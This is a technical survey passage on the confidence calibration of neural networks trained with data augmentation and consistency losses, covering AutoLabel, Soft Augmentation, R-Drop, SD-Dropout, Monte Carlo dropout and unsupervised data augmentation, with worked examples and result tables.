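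Memorising the training labels would do little harm unless the network could also recognise which photograph a blurred image came from. Suppose many training photographs look the same when blurred, 65% of them are labelled "cat", and the network has memorised every label, so it gives the clean photographs cat probabilities of 0.99 or 0.01. The average target for the blurred images is still 0.647, close to the 65% that are labelled "cat". But if the network recognises the sources, it can predict 0.99 for the blurred cats and 0.01 for the rest, which brings the penalty to zero. It then never learns that blur should reduce its confidence, and it may be just as confident about a blurred test image whose source it has never seen.

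Ordinary training on altered copies has the same weakness. With unlimited data, training on the original labels also leads to a prediction of 0.65, because 65% of the identical copies would be cats. With limited data, the network can fit each label separately. A consistency loss has an advantage only when the clean predictions carry more information than the labels, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "fox". Once the network has memorised the photograph's label, that advantage disappears. On unlabelled images, the network has no labels to memorise, but its clean predictions may be overconfident, and the consistency loss passes that overconfidence on to its predictions for the altered copies.

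Applying new random alterations in each pass through the data makes individual copies harder to memorise. Stronger alterations also hide the original input better, but they are more likely to change the correct label.

If both the clean and corrupted predictions can change, the penalty also draws the clean predictions towards each other. In the earlier example, the two sources have true cat probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. If corruption always turns both into the same image, there are three predictions, which we assume can vary freely. With an ordinary label loss on the clean images and a one-way KL penalty with a weight of 1, the total loss is lowest when the clean predictions are 0.83 and 0.51 and the corrupted one is 0.67.

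The corrupted prediction ends up close to the ideal 0.65, but both clean predictions are wrong. The network is underconfident about the first photograph and now calls the second one a cat, although the chance of that is only 35%. A stop-gradient on the clean side avoids this direct distortion. But a network that has memorised its training images is already too confident on clean test images, and lowering that confidence may help. This could explain why losses that adjust both predictions sometimes improve clean calibration even though they miss the ideal target.

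### AutoLabel

Researchers can also lower a model's confidence on distorted images by changing the labels. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a heavily altered image should have a less confident label than the original. Their method, AutoLabel, sorts alterations into groups by strength and learns a label confidence for each group. For AugMix, it uses 15 groups, defined by the number of operations in a chain and the share of the original image in the mixture.

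All labels start at a confidence of 1. After each pass through the training data, AutoLabel applies the same alterations to held-out images and measures accuracy, average confidence and ECE for each group. It then updates the label confidence $c$:

$$c \leftarrow c - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{ECE} \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}).$$

With the step size of $\alpha = 0.02$ used for AugMix, each pass lowers the label confidence of an overconfident group with an ECE of 0.10 by 0.002, so fifty such passes would lower it from 1 to 0.90. The label confidence never falls below the accuracy on the held-out images, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. Held-out images are used because the averaging argument requires the network's accuracy on altered images whose sources it has not memorised.

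The next table gives results, in percent, for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. The last two columns estimate average confidence as accuracy plus ECE, assuming overconfidence throughout. "Fixed smoothing" is ordinary label smoothing.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Confidence, clean | Confidence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
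| Standard | 79.5 | 52.0 | 6.1 | 17.6 | 85.6 | 69.6 |
| AugMix | 81.1 | 64.3 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| AugMix, fixed smoothing | 81.3 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 83.9 | 71.1 |
| AugMix, AutoLabel | 81.9 | 65.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 83.7 | 69.7 |

AugMix improves calibration on corrupted images by raising accuracy, while AutoLabel does so mostly by lowering confidence. Compared with standard training, AugMix raises confidence on these images by 5.6 points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy still shrinks because accuracy rises by 12.3 points. Adding AutoLabel removes another 6.7 points of ECE, of which 5.5 come from lower confidence. The final network is about as confident on corrupted images as the standard one, but its accuracy is 13.5 points higher.

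Fixed label smoothing provides about two-thirds of AutoLabel's improvement on corrupted images. Adapting the labels to the distortion adds the rest while leaving clean confidence almost the same. AutoLabel also repeatedly used 5,000 held-out images, and Qin and colleagues did not compare it with a temperature fitted to altered copies of those images, which might capture part of the gain with much less computation.

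AutoLabel can also correct underconfidence. With the strongest setting of Mixup, whose blended labels often assign too little confidence, it reduced clean ECE on CIFAR-100 from 5.5% to 1.2%. In adversarial training, it reduced ECE from 8.0% to 3.7% on clean images and from 13.5% to 6.2% on corrupted ones. An earlier method that softens the labels of adversarial images by a preset formula had ECEs of 7.9% and 16.1%, respectively. Measuring the appropriate confidence for altered images seems to work better than setting it by a fixed formula, at least in this test.

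### Whether AutoLabel's AugMix baseline used the JSD loss

The AugMix network in these tests is not clear evidence about consistency training, because it may have been trained without AugMix's consistency loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Qin and colleagues mention this loss in their survey of earlier work but never state whether they kept it, and the training they describe has only a cross-entropy loss on altered images. They also say that AugMix originally gives such images fully confident labels, but Hendrycks and colleagues apply the label loss only to the clean image. Qin and colleagues also used one augmentation chain instead of three, which gave higher accuracy.

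Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, trained on AugMix images but left out the JSD to save computation. Their single ResNeXt had an ECE of 8.2% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 15.7% on corrupted ones, compared with 6.9% and 19.9% with standard training. Accuracy under corruption rose by 12.3 points, the same as in the AutoLabel tests, and the implied confidence rose by 8.1. The altered images alone therefore make the network both more accurate and more confident under corruption.

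We can roughly estimate what the JSD adds by comparing Stickland and Murray's networks, which were trained without it, with a single network from Hendrycks and colleagues and ensembles from Wen and colleagues, which were trained with it. All figures are calibration errors in percent on corrupted images. Each AugMix result is listed beside the result for the network trained without AugMix in the same paper.

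| Network, data and measure | Untreated | AugMix, no JSD | Untreated | AugMix with JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNeXt, CIFAR-10-C, RMS | 15.4 | 7.1 | 16.4 | 8.3 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10-C, ECE | 13.2 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100-C, ECE | 19.9 | 10.7 | 19.1 | 7.1 |

The single networks have the same architecture, and the JSD brings no visible improvement in their calibration, although the network trained with it has a lower classification error (10.9% against 13.2%). The RMS figures use different bins, and the smaller bins in the 2019 paper tend to give slightly higher errors, so the two results may be practically equal. In the ensembles, the network with the JSD is better calibrated by 1.8 and 3.6 points. But those ensembles also use a different architecture, and Stickland and Murray trained theirs on only 45,000 of the 50,000 images. The comparison is consistent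 with a moderate benefit from the JSD but gives little support for a large one.

AutoLabel's AugMix baseline, which omits JSD, becomes worse calibrated as corruption grows more severe, while AugMix's own curve stayed nearly flat. The missing JSD does not by itself explain this difference, because the choice of data also matters. AugMix's flat curve came from ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-10 the full method also became worse calibrated under corruption. In the AutoLabel tests, the baseline's ECE rose from 1.5% on clean ImageNet images to 4.9% on corrupted ones, a smaller increase than on CIFAR-100.

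ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so a network may memorise less of ImageNet. When Qin and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of ImageNet, AugMix with ordinary labels became much worse calibrated, while AutoLabel kept calibration error low on clean images and much lower than the baseline on corrupted ones. These results fit the memorisation argument, although less data also lowers accuracy.

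The JSD may still have helped flatten the original curve if it lowered confidence enough to make the network underconfident on clean images. A plot of confidence minus accuracy at each severity would show whether this happened.

### Soft Augmentation and the limits of softer labels

AutoLabel learns its label confidences, but a simple formula can also set them. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, shift the crop of a training image so that part of it disappears, and lower the label's confidence according to the visible share $v$:

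$$c = 1 - (1 - c_{\min})(1 - v)^k.$$

$c_{\min}$ is the chance level, which is 0.01 for 100 classes, and the chosen value of $k$ is 2. The label confidence is about 0.95 with 77% of the image visible, 0.75 with half visible, and 0.01 with nothing visible. The curve roughly matches the results of a study of human vision, in which people recognised objects well until about half was hidden and then quickly got worse.

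The two ends of the curve match the averaging argument. A complete image keeps its full label, while a blank one could have come from any photograph, so its ideal prediction is the average over the whole training set, or 1% for each of 100 equally common classes. For partly hidden images, the formula is only an approximation because it depends on the size of the hidden area and ignores what that area contained. It also spreads the confidence taken from the true class evenly over the other classes, even though a half-hidden truck looks more like a bus than a flower. Liu and colleagues suggest future work on targets that reflect such confusions. A consistency loss can already do this in principle, since its target is a full set of class probabilities.

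Softer labels made much stronger cropping useful. With standard crops of up to four pixels, a ResNet-18 had 20.8% error on CIFAR-100. Extending the range to 16 pixels with ordinary labels raised the error by 2.2 points. Soft Augmentation, which in its best version also gives heavily cropped images less weight in the loss, reduced error to 18.3%, compared with 19.5% for fixed smoothing. Combined with TrivialAugment, the method cut ECE by more than half and gave better calibration than ensembles of five networks.

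Later work found that these gains do not extend to every set of alterations. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the transformations in TrivialAugment, setting label confidences from human studies, another network's accuracy or simple curves. Softer labels helped with individual transformations, but as more were combined, the benefit disappeared and then turned into a loss, especially on corrupted images. The table shows accuracy in percent for a Wide ResNet trained with TrivialAugment, averaged over five runs.

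| Labels | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.2 | 62.6 | 31.0 |
| Fixed smoothing | 80.3 | 63.3 | 32.6 |
| Adaptive, down to 0.7 | 80.4 | 62.4 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, down to chance | 79.7 | 60.0 | 26.4 |

No improvement over ordinary labels exceeds the variation between runs, but the harm from the steepest curve does. That curve removes almost all label information at the maximum strength of a transformation, even if the object is still recognisable. Siedel and colleagues suggest that such uncertain labels keep a network from learning to ignore the transformation. Similarly, soft cropping without TrivialAugment raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.6% to 78.0% but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 46.1% to 43.5%.

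These results conflict only partly with AutoLabel, which improved accuracy and calibration on a diverse set of alterations. AutoLabel never sets a label's confidence below the network's held-out accuracy, so it avoids the extreme softening that did the most harm in the 2025 study. That study also measured accuracy but not ECE. By the identity, a 2.6-point loss in corrupted accuracy widens the gap by 2.6 points if confidence stays the same, but calibration can still improve if an overconfident network's confidence falls by more than that. Its results therefore don't rule out that softer labels help calibration while hurting accuracy.

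### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Researchers can use disagreement between predictions to estimate confidence instead of training the network to remove it. In *Consistency Calibration*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) alter a test image many times and replace the trained network's original confidence with the share of altered copies that receive the same answer. If the network labels 70 of 100 copies "cat", the new confidence is 0.70.

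With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 100 copies per image, random crops and flips greatly reduced ECE. Adding small colour changes reduced it further, to less than temperature scaling achieved. But beyond a certain strength, accuracy began to fall and ECE rose sharply. Adding blur worsened both. The method therefore depends on alterations strong enough to expose uncertainty but weak enough to leave the object recognisable.

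Consistency training may interfere with this signal. If a network has learned to give the same answer for every altered copy, its answers for all 100 copies agree and the new confidence is 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Tao and colleagues define perfect calibration as a match between confidence and this agreement, so a network that is always certain and consistent but often wrong would meet their definition while failing the ordinary one, which requires confidence to match accuracy.

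Their preferred version adds random noise to the logits instead of the image, so it needs only one pass through the network. The noise level is chosen to minimise ECE on held-out data. But the new confidence depends only on the original logits and the noise level, much as in temperature scaling. If a corrupted image produces the same logits as a clean one, this version gives both the same confidence, apart from random variation, while altering the images could still reveal a difference.

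## R-Drop: agreement between two dropout passes

AugMix and MaCS compare predictions for an image and an altered copy of it. R-Drop compares two predictions for the same unaltered input, which differ only because dropout disables different random units in each pass. This avoids the risk of changing the input's correct label, but it also means that R-Drop doesn't train the network on corrupted inputs. Liang and colleagues tested R-Drop mainly on text.

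### Dropout

Dropout is a standard way to limit overfitting. At each training step, it switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability and scales up the remaining units so that each unit's average value stays the same. With a dropout rate of 0.5, for example, a unit with a value of 2 becomes either 0 or 4. Dropout is turned off at test time.

The full network that makes the final predictions differs from the thinned-out versions used in training, and its confidence can differ too. Suppose one hidden unit in a two-class network gives the right class a logit lead of 2.2. With every unit active, the right class has a probability of 0.90. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the lead is either 0 or 4.4, so the probability is either 0.50 or 0.99, with an average of 0.74. Switching dropout off therefore raises average confidence by 0.16. R-Drop could affect calibration by making the dropout versions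 agree more closely, which would reduce this increase.

### One training step

An R-Drop step works as follows:

1. Repeat every example, so that a batch of 32 sentences becomes 64 rows.
2. Run the network once on the doubled batch. Dropout switches off different units for each row, so the two copies of a sentence give two predictions, $p_1$ and $p_2$.
3. Add up the label losses of both copies.
4. Add the symmetrised KL between the two predictions, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.
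5. Update the network, with gradients flowing through both predictions.

The loss for one example is

$$L = -\ln p_1(y) - \ln p_2(y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)\bigr].$$

Suppose the two passes give the predictions from the earlier example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), with the first class correct. The label terms push the first logit up by 0.1 in the confident pass and by 0.4 in the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty barely changes these pushes, so both passes become more confident. With $\alpha = 5$, the penalty outweighs the label terms. The net push on the first logit is −1.05 in the confident pass and +2.23 in the other, so the confident pass becomes less confident.

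Liang and colleagues used a weight of 5 for translation, 1 for language modelling, 0.7 for summarisation and 0.6 for image classification. For GLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks, they used weights from 0.1 to 1.0. This range includes the example's cancelling weight of 0.43, so R-Drop might restrain confidence on one task but not another.

### A bound for linear models

Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why agreement between passes should help. Let $L_{\text{full}}$ be the training-set loss with all units active and $L_{\text{drop}}$ the average loss with dropout on. If the average KL divergence between two passes is at most $\varepsilon$, then

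$$|L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{drop}}| \le c\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $c$ is a constant. In the one-unit example, the losses are 0.105 and 0.353, a gap of 0.248.

The proposition covers only a linear model with normalised weights, but the experiments use Transformers, which have many nonlinear layers. The proof also has gaps. It applies dropout to the logits instead of the features that produce them, and it treats the softmax as invertible, although adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

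Even a complete proof of the bound would not show whether R-Drop improves calibration, because the bound compares two losses on the training set, and both can be low while the network is overconfident on new inputs.

### The 2021 results

R-Drop improved performance on every type of task that Liang and colleagues tried. Higher BLEU and GLUE scores and lower perplexity mean better performance.

| Task and network | Without R-Drop | With R-Drop |
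|---|---|---|
| Eight IWSLT translation directions, Transformer (average BLEU) | 32.44 | 34.68 |
| GLUE, BERT-base (average score) | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large (average score) | 88.93 | 89.73 |
| WikiText-103 language modelling, Transformer (test perplexity) | 26.62 | 24.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 image network (accuracy, %) | 92.64 | 93.29 |

Neither the paper nor its appendices measure calibration. The closest metric they report is perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word. Perplexity falls from 26.62 to 24.94, which is a drop in NLL of 0.065 nats per word. Some or all of that drop could come from better predictions rather than more accurate confidence.

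The translation experiments isolate the effect of the KL penalty, which many of the image studies failed to do. Liang and colleagues trained a German-to-English network on the doubled batch with both label losses but without the penalty, so this control differs from R-Drop only in that term.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard | 34.64 |
| Two passes, label losses only | 34.93 |
| Two passes with the KL penalty (R-Drop) | 37.25 |

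R-Drop's agreement penalty accounts for 2.32 of the 2.61 BLEU points gained, or 89%. A single R-Drop network scored higher than an ensemble of six ordinary networks, which reached 36.92. BLEU does not measure calibration, so this result does not show that R-Drop is as well calibrated as the ensemble.

The GLUE gains are less certain because Liang and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each task and reported results on the development sets. Some of the improvement could come from choosing the best of several settings. On MNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, accuracy fell from 84.5% with a weight of 0.5 to 83.4% with 1.0 and 82.3% with 1.5. Accuracy without R-Drop was 83.8% in the main results, so too strong a penalty may be worse than none.

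*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) also reports mixed results with R-Drop, in a system that labels private information in text. With a weight of 1.0, R-Drop raised an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.6 points in an intermediate version tested on seven languages. In a later version tested on twenty languages, the same setting lowered F1 by 0.5 points (95% interval from −0.80 to −0.20), and the developers left it out.

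### Agreement inside the layers

R-Drop compares only the final outputs. *Layer-wise Regularized Dropout for Neural Language Models* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to every layer of a Transformer. Its method, LR-Drop, keeps R-Drop's output penalty and adds the mean squared differences between the two passes' hidden states and between their attention matrices, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Each of the three penalties has its own weight, between 0.01 and 0.5 on GLUE.

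| Network | Standard | R-Drop | LR-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.85 | 84.06 | 84.55 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.93 | 89.73 | 90.41 |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.46 | 90.03 | 90.68 |

LR-Drop's average GLUE scores are 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than R-Drop's. For BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, the R-Drop scores match the 2021 figures on every task, so Ni and colleagues probably reused them instead of retraining the networks. Differences in set-up may therefore explain part of these small gains. The scores measure performance, not calibration.

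### Calibration measurements

Few calibration figures have been published for R-Drop. *AttentionDrop* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2025) reports R-Drop's ECE on CIFAR-10 images. *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports ECE on CIFAR-100 for SD-Dropout, a closely related method. There seem to be no published ECE figures for text, where R-Drop is mostly used.

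SD-Dropout also penalises the symmetrised KL between two dropout predictions, but it applies dropout only to the features entering the last layer. The rest of the network runs once, so the method takes less compute than R-Drop. The label loss uses a prediction without dropout, so it trains the full network that makes the final predictions.

The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent. The last column is again an estimate of average confidence. In "mutual learning", two networks also learn from each other's predictions.

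| Data and network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Dropout | 93.5 | 4.5 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | R-Drop | 94.1 | 3.8 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard | 74.8 | 12.0 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | SD-Dropout | 77.0 | 7.5 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Mutual learning | 78.9 | 5.8 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Mutual learning and SD-Dropout | 78.8 | 3.9 | 82.7 |

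R-Drop's improvement on CIFAR-10 is small and could come entirely from higher accuracy, because the implied confidence hardly changes. The source is also weak. Baig and colleagues report using a single fixed random seed, so a difference of 0.7 points could be chance. They also credit R-Drop to the wrong researchers and, in their theoretical section, give a finite value for an infinite KL divergence.

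The evidence for SD-Dropout is better. Its 4.5-point reduction in ECE comes about equally from higher accuracy and lower confidence. When Lee and colleagues added it to mutual learning, accuracy barely changed but ECE fell by 1.9 points, probably because confidence was lower. ECE also fell when they combined SD-Dropout with three other methods that train a network on its own predictions.

These comparisons don't isolate the agreement penalty's effect, because Lee and colleagues report no ECE for ordinary dropout. Dropout alone can improve calibration. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) found that applying dropout to the small weight matrices LoRA adds during fine-tuning lowered a language model's ECE on several GLUE tasks. Some of SD-Dropout's gain might therefore remain without the penalty.

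Lee and colleagues also tested whether gradients should flow through both predictions. They tried holding the first distribution in each KL term fixed, holding the second fixed, and letting both change. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.6%, 76.3% and 77.0% respectively, compared with 74.8% for standard training. Letting both change was also best on two other datasets, one of bird photographs and one of dog photographs, though by only 0.1 points on the dogs. They did not measure how this choice affects calibration.

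### Results on corrupted images

Lee and colleagues also tested SD-Dropout on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but measured only accuracy. Average accuracy rose 0.8 points, from 47.5% to 48.3%, compared with 2.2 points on clean images. It improved for nine corruption types and fell for six, including all three kinds of noise.

| Corruption | Standard | SD-Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.1 | 21.9 |
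| Shot noise | 31.2 | 30.2 |
| Impulse noise | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| Defocus blur | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| Fog | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| JPEG compression | 52.4 | 51.2 |

Stability to internal noise thus did not make this network more robust to image noise. The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images increased from 27.3 to 28.7 points. By the confidence-gap identity, confidence would have to fall by 1.4 points more than before to keep the extra overconfidence under corruption from growing. R-Drop applies dropout throughout the network, so its effect could differ, but it exposes the network to no more corrupted inputs than SD-Dropout does.

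### Why BLEU gains do not imply better calibration in translation

R-Drop's performance gains are largest in translation, but better translations need not come with better calibration. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured translation quality and calibration for English-to-German networks trained with and without dropout and label smoothing, though none of these networks used R-Drop.

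| Label smoothing | Dropout | BLEU | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 23.03 | 25.49 |
| yes | no | 24.51 | 14.99 |
| no | yes | 27.52 | 20.75 |
| yes | yes | 27.65 | 14.26 |

Dropout alone raised BLEU by 4.5 points and lowered ECE by 4.7. Adding label smoothing to dropout raised BLEU by only 0.13 but lowered ECE by another 6.5 points. R-Drop's gain of about two BLEU points therefore gives little indication of its effect on ECE. Liang and colleagues' translation models already used both dropout and label smoothing, so R-Drop would have to improve on a baseline like the one in the last row.

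### A possible cost for Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between dropout passes that R-Drop reduces. Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs of many passes with dropout left on at test time, and the spread of those outputs indicates how uncertain the network is (*Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applies the method to language models that answer mathematics questions.

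Mutual information is a common measure of this spread, and for equally weighted passes it equals their JSD. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses it because it separates disagreement between passes from ordinary uncertainty. If every pass gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the prediction is uncertain but the mutual information is zero.

The mutual information has a direct link to R-Drop's penalty. Write $p_\xi$ for the prediction with dropout mask $\xi$ and $\bar p$ for the average over all masks. Since KL divergence is convex in its second argument,

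$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\xi\,\|\,\bar p) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\xi'}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\xi\,\|\,p_{\xi'}).$$

The left side is the mutual information, and the right side is the average of R-Drop's penalty over independent pairs of masks. If training reduces the average penalty on an input to 0.01, the mutual information on that input is at most 0.01.

In the example, passes that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have a mutual information of 0.063. If R-Drop moved the predictions to (0.78, 0.22) and (0.72, 0.28), the mutual information would fall 96% to 0.0024, but the average prediction would still be (0.75, 0.25). R-Drop can therefore remove nearly all of the measured disagreement between the passes without changing the confidence of the averaged prediction.

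The inequality guarantees this only for inputs on which the penalty is small, such as the training data. We can infer that the signal also weakens on new inputs, but no study appears to have measured this for R-Drop. Passes might still disagree on unfamiliar or corrupted inputs, where the signal is most useful. Lee and colleagues write that SD-Dropout reduces the variation between dropout samples, but they report no measurement of it.

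Less disagreement between dropout passes could also affect the calibration of their averaged prediction. *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (2019) treats the passes as members of an ensemble and argues that, at equal average accuracy, more diverse passes give a lower calibration error. R-Drop reduces diversity but often raises accuracy, so the two effects work against each other.

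The potential loss depends on how well Monte Carlo dropout works without R-Drop. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) notes that ordinary dropout passes are already too similar and strongly underestimate the variance. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), which tests models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, Monte Carlo dropout often lowered ECE, but almost never by a statistically significant amount.

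*SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a complete failure of dropout uncertainty in a network that detects coughs in sound recordings. Even without R-Drop, the dropout passes agreed on wrong answers. The prediction averaged over 20 passes had an entropy of 0.451 when it was wrong and 0.571 when it was right, so the network was less uncertain about its mistakes. On one dataset, keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty reduced accuracy by 17.8 points.

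## Unsupervised data augmentation: agreement on unlabelled text

R-Drop needs a label for every example, but unsupervised data augmentation (UDA) applies consistency training to unlabelled text, which is usually plentiful. This creates a new calibration problem. With 20 labelled reviews and thousands of unlabelled ones, the network's own predictions supply most of the training signal, so overconfidence in them can feed back into training.

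### The two losses

Xie and colleagues add a label loss on a small labelled set $\mathcal{L}$ to a consistency loss on a large unlabelled set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{L}}\bigl[-\ln p(y\mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in \mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\tilde p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $x'$ is an altered copy of $x$, and a stop-gradient holds the clean prediction $\tilde p$ fixed. Each step of fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, used 32 labelled and 224 unlabelled examples.

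Suppose a labelled positive review calls a film "gripping". The network learns to associate the word with positive reviews and gives an unlabelled review that contains it a 0.80 probability of being positive. A paraphrase that replaces "gripping" with "kept me on the edge of my seat" gets 0.55. The consistency loss pulls 0.55 towards 0.80, so the network learns that the new phrase is also positive without needing a label for it. If the prediction for the original review is wrong, the loss spreads the mistake to the paraphrase in the same way.

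### Back-translation and word replacement

Back-translation produces a paraphrase by translating a text into another language and back. "I almost left halfway through, but the ending won me over" might come back from French as "I nearly walked out in the middle, but the ending convinced me." Xie and colleagues sampled the translations at random instead of always taking the most likely wording. Sampling temperatures from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. At 0 the paraphrases were accurate but identical, and at 1 they were varied but barely readable.

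Back-translation gives little control over which words are kept, and losing a keyword can matter when the task is to identify a text's topic. For DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic, Xie and colleagues therefore replaced only uninformative words. For example, "The novelist was born in a small village near Turin" might become "The novelist has born at the small village with Turin," which is ungrammatical but still has a clear topic.

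The method scores each word by TF-IDF, which multiplies its frequency in the text by a measure of its rarity in the whole collection. A word with score $s_i$ is replaced with probability

$$\min\!\left(\frac{0.7\,(C - s_i)}{Z},\; 1\right),$$

where $C$ is the highest score in the text and $Z$ is the average of $C - s_i$. For three words with scores of 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0, 0.7 and 1. The replacements are also mostly uninformative words, so that they don't introduce a new topic.

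Random word replacement is cruder than back-translation but can work nearly as well. On Yelp-5, where the task is to predict a review's star rating, a network with 2,500 labels and no pretraining had an error of 50.8%. UDA reduced this to 43.4% with random word replacement and to 41.4% with back-translation.

### Twenty labels on IMDb

UDA's best-known result is on IMDb film reviews, which the network classifies as positive or negative. In a paper first posted in April 2019, Xie and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.20% with 20 labelled reviews. With 25,000 labelled reviews, the best earlier system without BERT had an error rate of 4.32%, and BERT-large had 4.51%.

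The comparison with BERT-large is slightly uneven because the 20-label network had also been pretrained further on unlabelled reviews. Starting from the ordinary BERT-large, UDA reached an error of 4.78%, slightly worse than full supervision. Much of the improvement came from the further pretraining, which brought the error with 20 labels to 6.50% even without UDA. Consistency training then lowered it by 2.3 points. For a network with no pretraining, consistency training lowered the error by 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.2%.

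Xie and colleagues did not measure calibration, but the error rates limit how overconfident the networks could be on average. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network with a 4.2% error rate can be overconfident by at most 4.2 points on average. The best UDA network on Yelp-5 had a 32.1% error rate, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by up to 32.1 points.

### Training signal annealing

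UDA has three optional additions that act directly on confidence. The first, training signal annealing, addresses the risk that the network memorises its few labelled examples long before it has learned much from the unlabelled ones. At step $t$ of $T$, it drops a labelled example from the loss if the network already gives the correct class a probability above a ceiling $\eta_t$. With $K$ classes,

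$$\eta_t = \frac1K + \alpha_t\left(1 - \frac1K\right),$$

where $\alpha_t$ follows one of three schedules. The table shows the resulting ceiling for two classes.

| Schedule | $\alpha_t$ | 10% of training | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $1 - e^{-5t/T}$ | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Linear | $t/T$ | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Exponential | $e^{5(t/T-1)}$ | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Xie and colleagues recommend the exponential schedule when labels are very scarce or the task is easy, and the log schedule when overfitting is less likely.

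Halfway through the linear schedule, a labelled review with a correct-class probability of 0.80 no longer pushes the network towards greater confidence, while uncertain and misclassified reviews still contribute to the loss. This counteracts the overfitting that Guo and colleagues linked to overconfidence. But the ceiling on the correct-class probability rises to 1 by the end of the schedule, so the method delays high confidence but does not prevent it. It does not directly affect the unlabelled examples.

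### Confidence masking and sharpening

The other two additions change the consistency loss. Confidence masking ignores an unlabelled example unless the largest probability in its clean prediction exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Sharpening makes the target more confident by applying a temperature $\tau$ below 1:

$$\tilde p^{(\tau)}_k = \frac{\tilde p_k^{\,1/\tau}}{\sum_j \tilde p_j^{\,1/\tau}}.$$

This is the temperature-scaling formula, but here it trains the network to be more confident.

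Xie and colleagues give masking and sharpening settings only for images. The sharpening temperature was 0.4, and the masking threshold was 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet with 10% of its labels. The risks of sharpening may therefore not apply to their text results.

With a temperature of 0.4, the exponent is 2.5. A target of (0.7, 0.3) becomes

$$\frac{0.7^{2.5}}{0.7^{2.5} + 0.3^{2.5}} = \frac{0.410}{0.410 + 0.049} \approx 0.893,$$

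or (0.893, 0.107). Suppose the prediction for the altered copy reaches this target. The same weights produce the clean prediction, so assume that it rises to 0.893 too. Sharpening it again gives a target of 0.995, and a third round gives 0.999998. Each round multiplies the difference between the two logits by 2.5.

This calculation used no labels. If 70% of such examples really belong to the first class, the network started out calibrated and ended up overconfident by 30 points. Real training moves in small steps, and the label loss can work against the drift. But while the consistency loss without sharpening has no gradient once the two predictions agree, sharpening still pushes confidence higher when they agree at 0.7.

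The next table shows the size of this push on the logit of the more likely class when the model gives the same two-class prediction for both versions of an example. A "hard label" gives that class a target probability of 1, which is what sharpening approaches as the temperature goes to zero.

| Shared confidence | No sharpening | Temperature 0.9 | Temperature 0.4 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
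| 0.6 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.193 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.096 | 0.100 |

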